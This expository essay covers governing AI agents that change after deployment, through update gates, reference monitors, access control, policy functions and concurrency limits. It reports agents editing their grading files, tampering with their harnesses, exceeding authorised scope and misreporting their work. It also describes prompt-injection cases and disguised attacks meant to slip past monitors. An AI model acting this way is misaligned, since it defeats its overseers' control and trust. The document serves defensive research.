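# Governing how deployed AI systems change: access control, consent, human approval and cryptographic authorisation

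## What can change in an AI system after deployment

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the software that runs it for people who rely on the results. Some of these systems only answer questions, while others, which engineers call agents, can also edit files, run programs, send messages and spend money. After some months of use, an agent may differ from the one its owner installed. Many agents write memories, add skills or change their own settings as they run, and a few receive new weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned.

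Governing such a system means deciding which of these changes to allow. Access control specifies who may do what to which resource. Policy rules add conditions, such as a spending limit. Consent is agreement by a person whose data or interests a change affects, while approval is a designated person's decision to allow a particular change. Cryptographic authorisation ties a permission to a digital signature that a machine can check. A permission produced by any of these mechanisms is an authorisation.

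Organisations have applied such controls for decades to ordinary software, which changes only when someone installs a new version. Most of the mechanisms designed for systems that learn, and so change, during use are recent proposals that researchers have tried only in small settings.

### The layers of a deployed system

In an invented example, a firm runs an accounts assistant that reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and pays them. The assistant is allowed to pay up to €500 per invoice and €2,000 per day, and a payment service outside the model enforces both limits. It keeps notes on suppliers and writes its own scripts for recurring tasks. Every week it also receives an updated adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the base model stays fixed.

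An AI system's memory holds records the system can look up later. Skills are reusable procedures, and a script is a procedure a computer can run directly. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and permissions. Tools are the operations the model can call, and credentials are the keys or passwords that make other computers accept those calls.

| Layer | In the accounts assistant | What undoing a change takes |
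| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The base model, from an outside developer | Restoring an older version, which also removes every good change since |
| Adapter | The weekly update | Going back to last week's file, with the same loss on a smaller scale |
| Memory | Notes on suppliers | Deleting the note, and whatever the assistant derived from it |
| Skills and scripts | A script that matches invoices to orders | Deleting the script and any copies |
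| Prompts and harness | Standing instructions, and the code that decides when to call which tool | Reverting the file; the tasks already run under it remain |
| Tools and credentials | The payment interface and its key | Revoking the key; payments already made stand |

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods, give a compact notation for most of this. They describe everything that an agent carries over into later work, as it stands in round *t* of its adaptation, by three components:

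$$A_t = (S_t,\; H_t,\; \theta_t)$$

where S stands for assets (memory, skills, tools and context), H for architecture (the harness, the order of work and the division of labour among several agents) and θ for the model's parameters, which is to say its weights. The order is one of depth. A lesson that enters a deeper layer can influence more decisions, and it becomes harder to attribute or reverse.

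*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) links the difficulty of correcting or removing what an agent has learned to where that experience is stored. Entries in an external store stay separate, so an operator can correct, version or delete them one at a time. Training spreads an experience across many weights, so it is hard to tell how far its influence extends or to remove it alone. External stores can also fail. A correct note can rank so low in search results that the agent never retrieves it again, and a routine that merges or summarises notes can overwrite an important record.

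The survey's three-part notation has no separate place for credentials because it describes competence, or what the system is able to do. Authority, or what the system is permitted to do, needs its own entry. For the accounts assistant, that entry would hold the two payment limits and the bank account they apply to.

### Actions, adaptations and grants

A state transition is any change in the AI system itself, its permissions or the world it acts on. An action changes the world, as when the assistant pays an invoice. An adaptation is a lasting change to the system during deployment, to its weights, memory, skills, prompts or configuration. The assistant adapts itself when it saves a note that a supplier always bills in dollars. A grant changes the assistant's authority, as when the finance director raises the limit per invoice from €500 to €800.

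The assistant's competence and authority can change independently. A new adapter may improve its reading of handwritten invoices without changing its payment limit, and raising that limit does not make it better at spotting forgeries. The definitions leave open whether a permission given to last week's version should carry over to this week's.

A single event can belong under all three headings. Suppose the assistant writes a script for registering new suppliers, and a manager installs it with one command. The command saves the script among the assistant's skills, attaches a credential that lets the assistant write to the firm's list of approved suppliers, and runs the script once, which adds a supplier to the list. The firm's records have changed, and the assistant has a new procedure and a new permission. No payment limit applies, since no money has moved. A colleague who checked the script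 for bugs would have examined the adaptation but could easily have missed the credential. Yet the assistant can now both add a payee and pay it, two powers that accountants normally split between two people.

The same Python code can be an action in one folder and an adaptation in another, so the type of file does not determine which kind of transition has occurred. Coding agents show this best, because they both produce code and are partly made of it. Zhou and colleagues treat repairing a customer's program as a change to the task artefact, and an edit as a change to the agent only if it reaches a component that the agent retains and reuses.

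### The frozen model and the expiry of evaluations

Most safety testing relies on a model's weights staying fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a large language model as a cycle of training, freezing, evaluation and deployment. Developers still improve their models, but in discrete steps. They collect feedback, train a new version away from users, test it and release it. Freezing makes the test informative because people then use the same model that the evaluators examined.

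The essay's example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developers train it on code repositories, fix its weights, evaluate it for safety and capability, and deploy it. Users work with the same CodeBot for months, until version 2 has gone through the same stages. Under continual learning, a model updates from new observations without being retrained from scratch, so CodeBot's weights shift each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. By month six, its weights differ from those the evaluators tested, even though no one has released a new version.

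Suppose CodeBot originally refused to write malware and knew little about exploiting software flaws. Security researchers then discuss vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns more about attacks. Other users object to its refusals, most of them in good faith, and an update rule that rewards user satisfaction makes it more willing to comply. CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of a test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. None of these changes requires an attacker. Continuous testing would not fully solve the problem, because CodeBot would also learn from the tests. These scenarios are hypothetical and include no measurements of how fast a real model would drift. Whatever the speed, a report on the original model M is evidence about M, while users now have the changed model M′.

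The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative separates memory and document retrieval from these other changes, on the grounds that an operator can delete a harmful document but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This distinction holds for repair but is too sharp for evaluation, because an assistant tested with an empty memory may act differently once it has six months of notes, even if its weights have not changed. Zhou and colleagues measure behavioural change as the distance between an agent's probabilities of choosing each action before and after an update, and this measure applies equally to new memory and new weights.

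Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, accordingly take the whole deployed system as the thing to assess: the model along with the rules for when to retrieve, remember, verify or call a person. They recommend putting new information into memory early, where a correction is cheap, and moving only stable patterns into the weights, with rules for writing, expiry and deletion in between. To detect change between versions *t* and *t*+1 they propose

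$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

where *g* gives the type of outcome that a version chooses for request *x*, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. If a new adapter made the accounts assistant pay 12 invoices out of 1,000 that the old version had sent to a human, and changed nothing else, *D* would be 1.2 per cent. The number flags cases for inspection and passes no verdict on them. It also has a blind spot, which its authors acknowledge: a version that pays the same invoices in the wrong amounts scores zero. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

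### Which layers change in practice

In 2026, "learning on the job" can mean very different things for an AI agent. Zhou and colleagues catalogued 14 coding products from documentation up to September and found that 13 retain changes to memory, skills or context. Three retain changes to the harness: Prime Agent, DeepSeek Harness and OpenBlock Agent, though OpenBlock Agent's inclusion is based partly on announced features. The documentation doesn't describe any of the 14 making lasting changes to its model's weights based on a user's repository, the project folder in which the agent works.

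The products also differ in whether and how a memory is checked before it is used. Google's Gemini CLI holds the memories and skills it extracts until the user approves them. Anthropic's Claude Code writes memory directly and lets the user inspect and edit it afterwards. GitHub Copilot checks a remembered fact against the current code before relying on it.

The survey gives several reasons for the gap in weight updates. A single repository provides little evidence, much of it correlated, and a successful repair does not show which parameters should change. An update can make the model forget other skills, or put one customer's private code into a component shared with other customers. Testing an update takes a lot of work because side effects can appear anywhere.

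Cursor, which sells a code editor, nevertheless updates the weights of its Composer coding model often by training it on real users' interactions. The company says this process yields a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, dates the company's description to March 2026 and gives five hours as the shortest interval.

Composer is consistent with the survey, because Cursor pools signals from many users into one shared model that belongs to no single repository. It fits less well with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 description of models as frozen, which judged continual learning at scale to be still some way off for frontier models. Each Composer checkpoint is fixed and could be tested, but nobody outside the company could evaluate it thoroughly in five hours, so for an external evaluator Composer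 differs little from CodeBot in practice.

Learning during deployment is older and more common outside language models. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) contrasts generative models, many of which do not update during use, with trading platforms and fraud-detection systems that adjust to production data. Continual learning is now also an option for industrial cameras. *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026), a short trade notice in Automation World, announces such a feature for MVTec's machine-vision software.

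Models that rewrite their own weights are still confined to the laboratory. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a preprint of 16 November 2026 by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded maths answers and a Python workspace with the training tools switched off. The model could test an edit up to 20 times and then submit or withdraw it. In the stricter of two protocols, the model submitted an edit in three of eight reported sessions and withdrew in the other five, and the best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. The work covers one model family and one subject and has not been peer reviewed. Fan,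 Liu and their colleagues ask that a person approve every self-made model.

On this evidence, the accounts assistant's notes and scripts are technology already in common use. If its weekly adapter was trained on the firm's own corrections, it would go beyond anything the survey found in the documentation of coding products.

### The gate

Whatever the layer, an adaptation can pass through the same simple control. The rule that Zhou and colleagues give for it comes to this:

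$$A_{t+1} = \begin{cases} A'_{t+1} & \text{when the gate accepts the update} \\ A_t & \text{when it does not} \end{cases}$$

The prime marks a proposed configuration. An update gate is the procedure that decides whether to accept an update. If the gate accepts it, the system's next state is the updated one. Otherwise the system stays as it was. Because the default is no change, an update has no effect on later work if the check failed or never ran.

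A fuller version of the formula makes acceptance depend on the validation results, a record of the update's origin and the authority behind it, and the scope within which the system may reuse it. The survey criticises products for often combining the separate decisions of proposing an update, testing it, authorising its installation and choosing where it applies. The weekly adapter might pass every test on the firm's invoices and still come from someone with no right to change the assistant. The formula doesn't specify how to test an update, which is a hard problem in itself. It also assumes that keeping the old state is safe, which is false if, say, a supplier has changed its bank details and the rejected update contained the correction.

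The moment of decision matters too. The survey separates four events:

$$t_{\text{observe}} \le t_{\text{propose}} \le t_{\text{adopt}} \le t_{\text{reuse}}$$

The assistant might see a payment fail on Monday, draft a script on Tuesday, have it adopted on Wednesday and first reuse it on Friday. The gate comes between drafting and adoption. A bad script can't do damage until Friday, so there is time for another check just before reuse. Copilot does roughly this with its remembered facts.

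Actions in the world can go through a gate of the same form. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts each tool call, computes the state the call would produce, and checks that state against a policy. If the policy forbids it, the monitor blocks the call and the recorded state doesn't change. Suppose the accounts assistant has already paid out €1,700 today and requests a payment of €450. The new total would be €2,150, which exceeds the €2,000 limit, so the monitor blocks the payment and the total stays at €1,700. The effect of a new adapter can't be calculated by simple addition like this. The only way to learn what the assistant would do with the adapter is to run it on trial cases, which can never cover everything, so the gate on adaptations has to rely on much weaker information than the gate on actions.

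### Who decides, and what enforces the decision

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts and from whom its authority comes, in this case the firm. Security engineers separate the decision point, which checks whether a request complies with the rules, from the enforcement point, which lies outside the model and lets the change through or stops it. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a policy engine receives facts about the proposed action, the event that prompted it and the authenticated identity of the principal, and returns "allow" or "deny". A monitor then releases the action to the tool or blocks it.

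The standard for such a monitor is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer when any of them might be malicious. His answer was the reference monitor: a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. He set three requirements:

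- The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch off the protection.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to the HIS 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor would. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions,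 far too many to verify, and teams hired to break into it had already succeeded.

An agent's monitor cannot be an instruction in its prompt. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the model receives such an instruction in the same stream of text as the untrusted material it is meant to control, and that this material can override it however carefully it is worded. Using a second model as a guard has a related weakness, because that model also reads text the agent can influence. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) extends the principle from actions to rules. A model may propose an action or a policy change, but it does not make the final decision on whether either takes effect.

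Placing the check in the harness removes it from the prompt. But a harness is more like GCOS III than a reference monitor, because it is large, developers keep extending it, and in some products the agent can edit parts of it. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit of self-improving systems that found agents tampering with their harnesses, and some of those edits remained in the version that the selection process ranked best. An enforcement point that the agent can rewrite fails the first requirement for a reference monitor. Even a sound monitor will enforce a bad policy, and Anderson assumed that other measures would establish who each user was.

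The accounts assistant's payment service comes fairly close to the standard. It is a short program outside the model, and it refuses a payment of €501 regardless of why the model requested it. But it checks only payments. No component controls the assistant's access to its notes or scripts, and the weekly adapter arrives by a separate route. If the assistant wrongly notes that one supplier's invoices need no matching order, the payment service will allow four payments of €480 to that supplier every day until somebody reads the note.

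## Access control

Each time an AI accounts assistant asks to pay an invoice, the payment service makes an access-control decision about whether the assistant (the subject) may pay (the operation) from the firm's bank account (the object). Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate this decision from authentication, which establishes who sent the request. The assistant's key proves that the request came from the assistant, but not that the assistant may make this particular payment. Surapani and colleagues want systems to make the access-control decision at every tool call, because a broad permission issued at the start of a task also covers actions that nobody had in mind.

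### Five models of permission

The access matrix, which the computer scientist Butler Lampson described in 1971, is a table with a row for every subject and a column for every object. Each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. The accounts assistant's row would contain "read" under invoices, "read, write" under its own notes, "pay" under the bank account and nothing under payroll.

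Roles save work when there are many subjects. The firm attaches a set of permissions to the role of payments clerk, and whoever holds the role, human or software, gets them all. Under attribute-based rules, access depends on facts about the subject, the object, the action and the circumstances, so the firm could allow a payment if the invoice matches an order and is for €500 or less. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Anyone who holds the token may use the object, so the system needs no list of names.

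Systems that use these models usually check a request once, when it arrives. Under usage control (UCON), which Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu set out in 2004, checks continue during use, and the use itself can change the facts the decision depends on. Suppose the assistant opens a session with the bank to pay a batch of invoices. Each payment adds to the day's total, and the session ends partway through the batch if the next payment would take the total past €2,000.

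All five models make similar assumptions about the subject. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) observes that capability systems treat the holder as fixed, and that usage control takes the subject's identity as given even when the subject's attributes change.

| Model | What the decision depends on | What it assumes about the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access matrix | The subject's name | The name still refers to the same system |
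| Roles | The role the subject holds | The system is still fit for the role |
| Attributes | Facts at the moment of the request | Someone records the facts that matter |
| Capabilities | Possession of a token | The holder has not changed |
| Usage control | Facts that change during use | The identity behind those facts is settled |

Attribute rules and usage control could account for a new adapter, because the adapter's version can be an attribute. Someone would first have to decide which permissions a new version should lose.

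### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege is the rule that a subject should have only the permissions its task requires. The accounts assistant needs to read orders and pay invoices, but not to add suppliers to the approved list, so the credential that came with its registration script breaks the rule.

That credential also makes the assistant a potential confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose a supplier writes on an invoice that it has changed banks and asks the firm to update its records. The assistant reads this and overwrites the account number in the supplier list. The access check allows the change because the assistant has permission to edit the list, even though the supplier who requested the change does not.

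Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection, in which text in a document steers an agent, as a form of this problem. They recommend that each decision draw on a record of who delegated authority to whom and a record of where the content behind the request came from. In the example, the second record would show that the change originated in an incoming invoice, which has no authority over the supplier list.

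Capabilities prevent some cases in which ordinary software is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it, because the requester must supply a token for the object it wants changed. They help less if an AI assistant already holds the token and a sentence in a supplier's invoice can persuade it to use it. Taking the token away works regardless of what the invoice contains. But the assistant must still be able to pay some suppliers, and paying a convincing forged invoice for €490 would be within its permissions.

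### Permissions that change during a task

Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because the permissions they need often become clear only once the work has begun. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a system that checks each call an agent makes to its tools. Each rule in the system's policy names a tool, sets conditions on the arguments (values) the agent passes to it, and allows or forbids matching calls. For example, a rule might allow the payment tool only for amounts up to €500 to a particular supplier. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule matches.

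A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have planted. As results come in, the model proposes updates. If *C(P)* is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies an update from *P* to *P′* automatically when

$$C(P') \subseteq C(P)$$

and asks for approval otherwise. The first kind of update is a narrowing and the second a widening. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one is still a widening. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold together, makes the comparison by searching for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. No language model takes part in that step, so hostile text cannot talk it into the wrong answer.

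In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent needs three more tools to do this, and adding them widens the policy, which requires approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, Progent automatically narrows the policy to allow messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the model follows it and proposes to allow outgoing email, the solver classifies the proposal as a widening and holds it for approval.

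Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

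In both tests, however, the researchers had the system approve every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore measure how well a language model, GPT-4o, wrote the policies, with no contribution from the approval step. Most of the protection on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which alone cut the attack success rate to 2.5 per cent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every widening, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates were widenings, so the reviewer had fairly few decisions to make.

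Progent does not stop attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as one that steers the agent towards the attacker's product among several valid options. It also does not check what the agent writes to the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's results could cause an update to relax the rules. With the solver, such a change requires approval, so the protection depends on how well the approver judges the request.

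### Names and effects

Rules about tools and arguments work when a tool behaves as described. But the accounts assistant writes its own scripts, and a tool that runs them can do whatever a script contains. A script named "tidy notes" might delete old notes or overwrite the list of approved suppliers. Checking only the name would treat these actions alike, so a check by effect covers what the action reads, changes, sends or spends.

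Lists of names are also hard to keep complete. One inventory that Surapani and colleagues cite found 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

Qin and colleagues make effects the basis of a gate, as part of a wider proposal about the identity of agents that learn. Their companion technical report, *Governed Individuation* (2026), gives the details. The gate sorts each action by the kinds of effect it has, such as repairing code, altering a test, reading a secret or changing a policy. In its simplest form the rule is

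$$\text{allow } \pi \iff E(\pi) \subseteq G$$

where *E(π)* is the set of effects that a verifier attributes to action *π*, and *G* is the set that the operator has granted. The label that the agent gives the action has no influence on the result.

Actions that are each permitted can be harmful in combination. The assistant may be allowed to read suppliers' bank details and to send email, but an email containing those details would be a leak. Combining the two sets of effects does not reveal the leak, because both sets are already inside *G*. The verifier must therefore count the flow of protected data to the outside as a separate effect. It can do this when one script contains both steps, but when the steps are in separate requests, it needs rules that take earlier actions into account.

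### Thirty-two attacks on four monitors

Qin and colleagues tested how much the choice between name and effect matters in a software repository where an agent edits files. They tried to cause four forbidden effects: altering the file that grades the agent's work, reading a secret, changing the policy and tampering with the audit log. They tried each in eight ways, from an open attempt to increasingly indirect routes to the same file. Without a monitor, all 32 attempts would have succeeded.

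| What the monitor examines | Attacks wrongly allowed |
| --- | --- |
| The action's name or stated purpose | 24 of 32 (75%) |
| Forbidden text in the request | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| The file to which the request points, worked out in advance | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| The file that the action opens as it runs | 0 of 32 (0%) |

The ranking of the four monitors is more convincing than the last monitor's record of zero failures. Each monitor performed identically across the four effects, so the experiment amounts to eight distinct cases, one for each method of disguise. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the monitors, and they built the last monitor, a dynamic effect tracer, after one of the methods had defeated the earlier monitors. Even if the eight methods were a random sample of all possible disguises, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 30 per cent. The tracer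 also follows only files opened within the process it watches, and covering other programs that the process starts would require a deeper tracer.

### Why no verifier can be exact

The gate's guarantee depends on a sound effect verifier, one that never underestimates what an action will do. Qin and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that an agent exceeds its authority at any point during *n* checks. In plain labels, it is

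$$\Pr[\text{unauthorised effect}] \le \delta_{\text{verifier}}(n) + \delta_{\text{bypass}} + \delta_{\text{forgery}}$$

The terms on the right are the probabilities that the verifier passes a forbidden action, that something bypasses the gate, and that someone forges the record of what the operator granted. The bound does not depend on what the agent has learned. An agent whose learned model of its limits is badly wrong will propose more actions that the gate refuses, but it will not gain authority. The proof assumes that the agent cannot write to the gate or the policy, which is Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

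Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no checker can always tell whether a script will overwrite a supplier list. If one could, it could also determine whether any given program ever finishes, by checking a script that runs the program in a sealed simulation and overwrites the list only if the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

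Qin and colleagues conclude that sound verification of fully open actions is undecidable in general. Their theorem rules out only a verifier that is always right. A verifier can still be sound if it rejects every script it cannot verify as safe, but it will then block some harmless scripts, perhaps so many that the agent becomes useless.

The tracer monitors a single run and stops it at the first forbidden step, so it does not have to predict what a program will do. But it does not undo the earlier steps. If it stopped a script between paying an invoice and marking it as paid, the assistant might pay again. Qin and colleagues recommend restricting agents to a limited set of well-defined actions whose effects a tracer can follow. The payment service already works this way, since it offers only one action.

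### Whether training could replace the gate

Access control takes effort and sometimes blocks useful work, and it would be unnecessary if a well-trained model reliably stayed within its instructions. There is some evidence that a model can resist most attacks without it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 with no added defence, compared with 39.9 per cent for GPT-4o. Progent still reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.5 per cent.

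Small models do much worse under pressure. Qin and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B faulty programs to repair and kept telling them that the check was still failing. Without a gate, Mistral edited the file that graded it in 27 per cent of runs and Qwen in 31 per cent. Each model had one task on which it did this in all 12 runs. None of the edits produced a passing result. With the gate on, all such edits were blocked, which is guaranteed if the verifier classifies them correctly. On those two tasks, neither model found a real repair with or without the gate.

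The researchers then tested whether a model could learn its limits from being refused. Three small models received records of earlier refusals, most of them from scenarios in which a robot chooses its actions. Each model wrote a general principle from these records and consulted it on new tasks. As a control, the researchers shuffled the records so that the reasons no longer matched the tasks. The table gives the share of new tasks on which the model still proposed a forbidden action.

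| Model | No record | Its own principle | Shuffled records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 26% | 22% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 43% | 28% |

The shuffled records worked at least as well as the principle. The models had apparently learned to avoid the general kinds of action that had been refused, without learning the operator's specific rule. A further test added permitted actions that resembled forbidden ones, such as reading a public settings file instead of a secret. Mistral's principle cut its violations from 86 to 11 per cent, but the model declined 26 per cent of the permitted actions, compared with none when it was simply told to be careful.

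These results are weak evidence about training. With seven new tasks per model, none of the improvements over having no record was statistically significant. In a second version built around software decisions, Mistral's principle eliminated violations and the shuffled records did not help, which reverses the main finding. More importantly, the models received the lessons as text in their prompts, with no change to their weights, so this kind of experiment cannot show what happens when a developer trains refusals into the weights.

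Two much stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, committed no violations and declined no permitted actions in the look-alike test, even without instructions about limits. The objection holds on this easy test. Qin and colleagues reply that the good conduct came from the developers' training, which the operator did not write and cannot inspect. A later version could behave differently while keeping the same name.

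Regular testing can miss such a change. Qin and colleagues gave the same two models 24 multiple-choice questions about matters such as planning a task and refusing a forbidden one. Both models chose the sound answer to every question in all three rounds, so the test could not have detected a swap of one for the other. The questions were too easy to separate good models, and the sound answer was always option A, so a model that always picked A would also have scored full marks. A harder test might well distinguish these two models, but it would not show how a replacement behaves in situations the test does not cover.

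OpenAI's experience in September 2026 shows how quickly this kind of behaviour can change between versions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Later that month OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

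According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe and misreported what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Neither article gives failure rates, so the size of the decline is hard to judge.

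Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation. OpenAI's test had ranked the two models in the opposite order.

OpenAI found the problem before any customer received GPT-6.1 Astra, which a defender of training could cite, but people outside the model made the decision to withhold it. Outside enforcement also has limits. The payment service could not correct a false account of the day's work or choose the right supplier among those the assistant may pay. Accurate reporting and the choice of supplier still depend on how the developer trained the model.

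*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives 17 November as the release date of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the firm moved its accounts assistant to that model, the assistant's row in the access matrix would stay the same, because the row belongs to the assistant and does not record which model it runs on.

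## Rules that depend on history and shared state

A policy constraint is a rule whose result may depend on what the system has already done and on state that it shares with others. The accounts assistant's daily limit has to be a rule of this kind, because whether a €450 payment is acceptable depends on how much has already been paid that day. An entry in an access matrix can't enforce the limit, since it applies in the same way to the first payment of the day and the tenth. Policy constraints can also catch harmful combinations of permitted steps, such as reading suppliers' bank details and then emailing an outsider.

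### The policy function

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, write every rule *j* as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

The output is the probability that the proposed action would break the rule. For most rules it is simply 0 or 1. The function has four arguments:

- *A* is the agent's registered identity, including its purpose, its owner and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its definition.
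- *Pᵢ* is the path so far: the *i* steps the agent has completed in this task, with their inputs and outputs.
- *s\** is the action the agent proposes next. It has a type and an input but no output yet, because the check comes first.
- *Σ* is the shared state, which holds facts about all the organisation's agents. The day's payment total belongs here, since the path covers only one task.

One of the paper's sample rules scores an outgoing email by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If the agent has read level 3 data on a scale of 4, the email scores 0.75. The organisation sets the thresholds at which an action passes, pauses or fails. Another rule needs the shared state, *Σ*, because a bank must keep its advisory and trading sides apart, and two agents can breach that barrier together while each stays within its own permissions.

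Access control is the special case

$$\pi_{\text{access}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \tau^* \in \text{Allowed}(A) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *τ\** is the type of the proposed action. The path, the action's input and the shared state all drop out. This describes the access matrix and roles well, but is unfair to usage control, which can already track a running total.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, is developing a product based on the framework. So far, the product's scores indicate severity, not measured probabilities.

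### Instructions in a prompt

An instruction in the prompt never to exceed €2,000 a day is not a policy function. Kaptein and colleagues point out that it makes some paths less likely but does not evaluate the next action or stop it.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compares prompts alone with a monitor that records which earlier events each action depended on. The test system searched drug labels for side effects, and each agent needed a supervisor's approval, given in the same session, before it could query the database. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials with prompts alone. No unauthorised queries went through with the monitor, and agents whose queries were refused obtained approval and tried again. All 15 final answers were correct under both arrangements.

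*PolicyGuide* (2026) turned an airline's customer-service policy into a graph of required steps. Agents with the graph in their own prompt succeeded on 48 per cent of 50 tasks, compared with 62 per cent when a separate verifier tracked their progress through the graph and corrected them. The verifier also uses a model, so the result is better evidence for tracking progress outside the agent than for strict enforcement.

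### Two payments and one limit

Moving the check outside the model leaves a timing problem. Suppose the firm has spent €1,700 of its €2,000 daily limit and the assistant processes two €200 invoices in parallel. The payment service reads the day's total, decides whether to approve the payment, and records it a moment later. If the service checks both invoices before recording either payment, it can approve both and bring the total to €2,100.

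| Step | Event | Recorded total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The service checks payment A: €1,700 + €200 = €1,900, so it allows A | €1,700 |
| 2 | The service checks payment B: €1,700 + €200 = €1,900, so it allows B | €1,700 |
| 3 | Payment A commits, meaning that it takes effect | €1,900 |
| 4 | Payment B commits | €2,100 |

Both checks were correct when the service made them, and the firm is €100 over its limit. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call this stale authorisation: the system acts on a permission after the state that justified it has changed. In their own example, two agents transfer money from different accounts belonging to one team. The transfers have no account in common, so a program that looks only for clashing changes to accounts finds nothing wrong. The clash is between one transfer's effect and the other's check:

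$$W_A \cap R_B \neq \varnothing$$

Here *W_A* is the set of facts that A changes, and *R_B* is the set of facts that the check on B reads. Both contain the team's budget.

Peng and Wu's standard for a correct system is policy-state serialisability. Whatever actually overlapped, the results must match some sequence in which the system finishes each action before it checks the next. If *Sᵢ* is the state before action *i* and *Eᵢ* is the action's effect, then

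$$S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E_i(S_i) & \text{if the rules allow action } i \text{ in state } S_i \\ S_i & \text{if they deny it} \end{cases}$$

If A runs first, the total rises to €1,900, and B then fails the check because it would bring the total to €2,100. If B runs first, A fails. Neither order ends at €2,100, so the execution in the table breaks the standard.

### Locks and their costs

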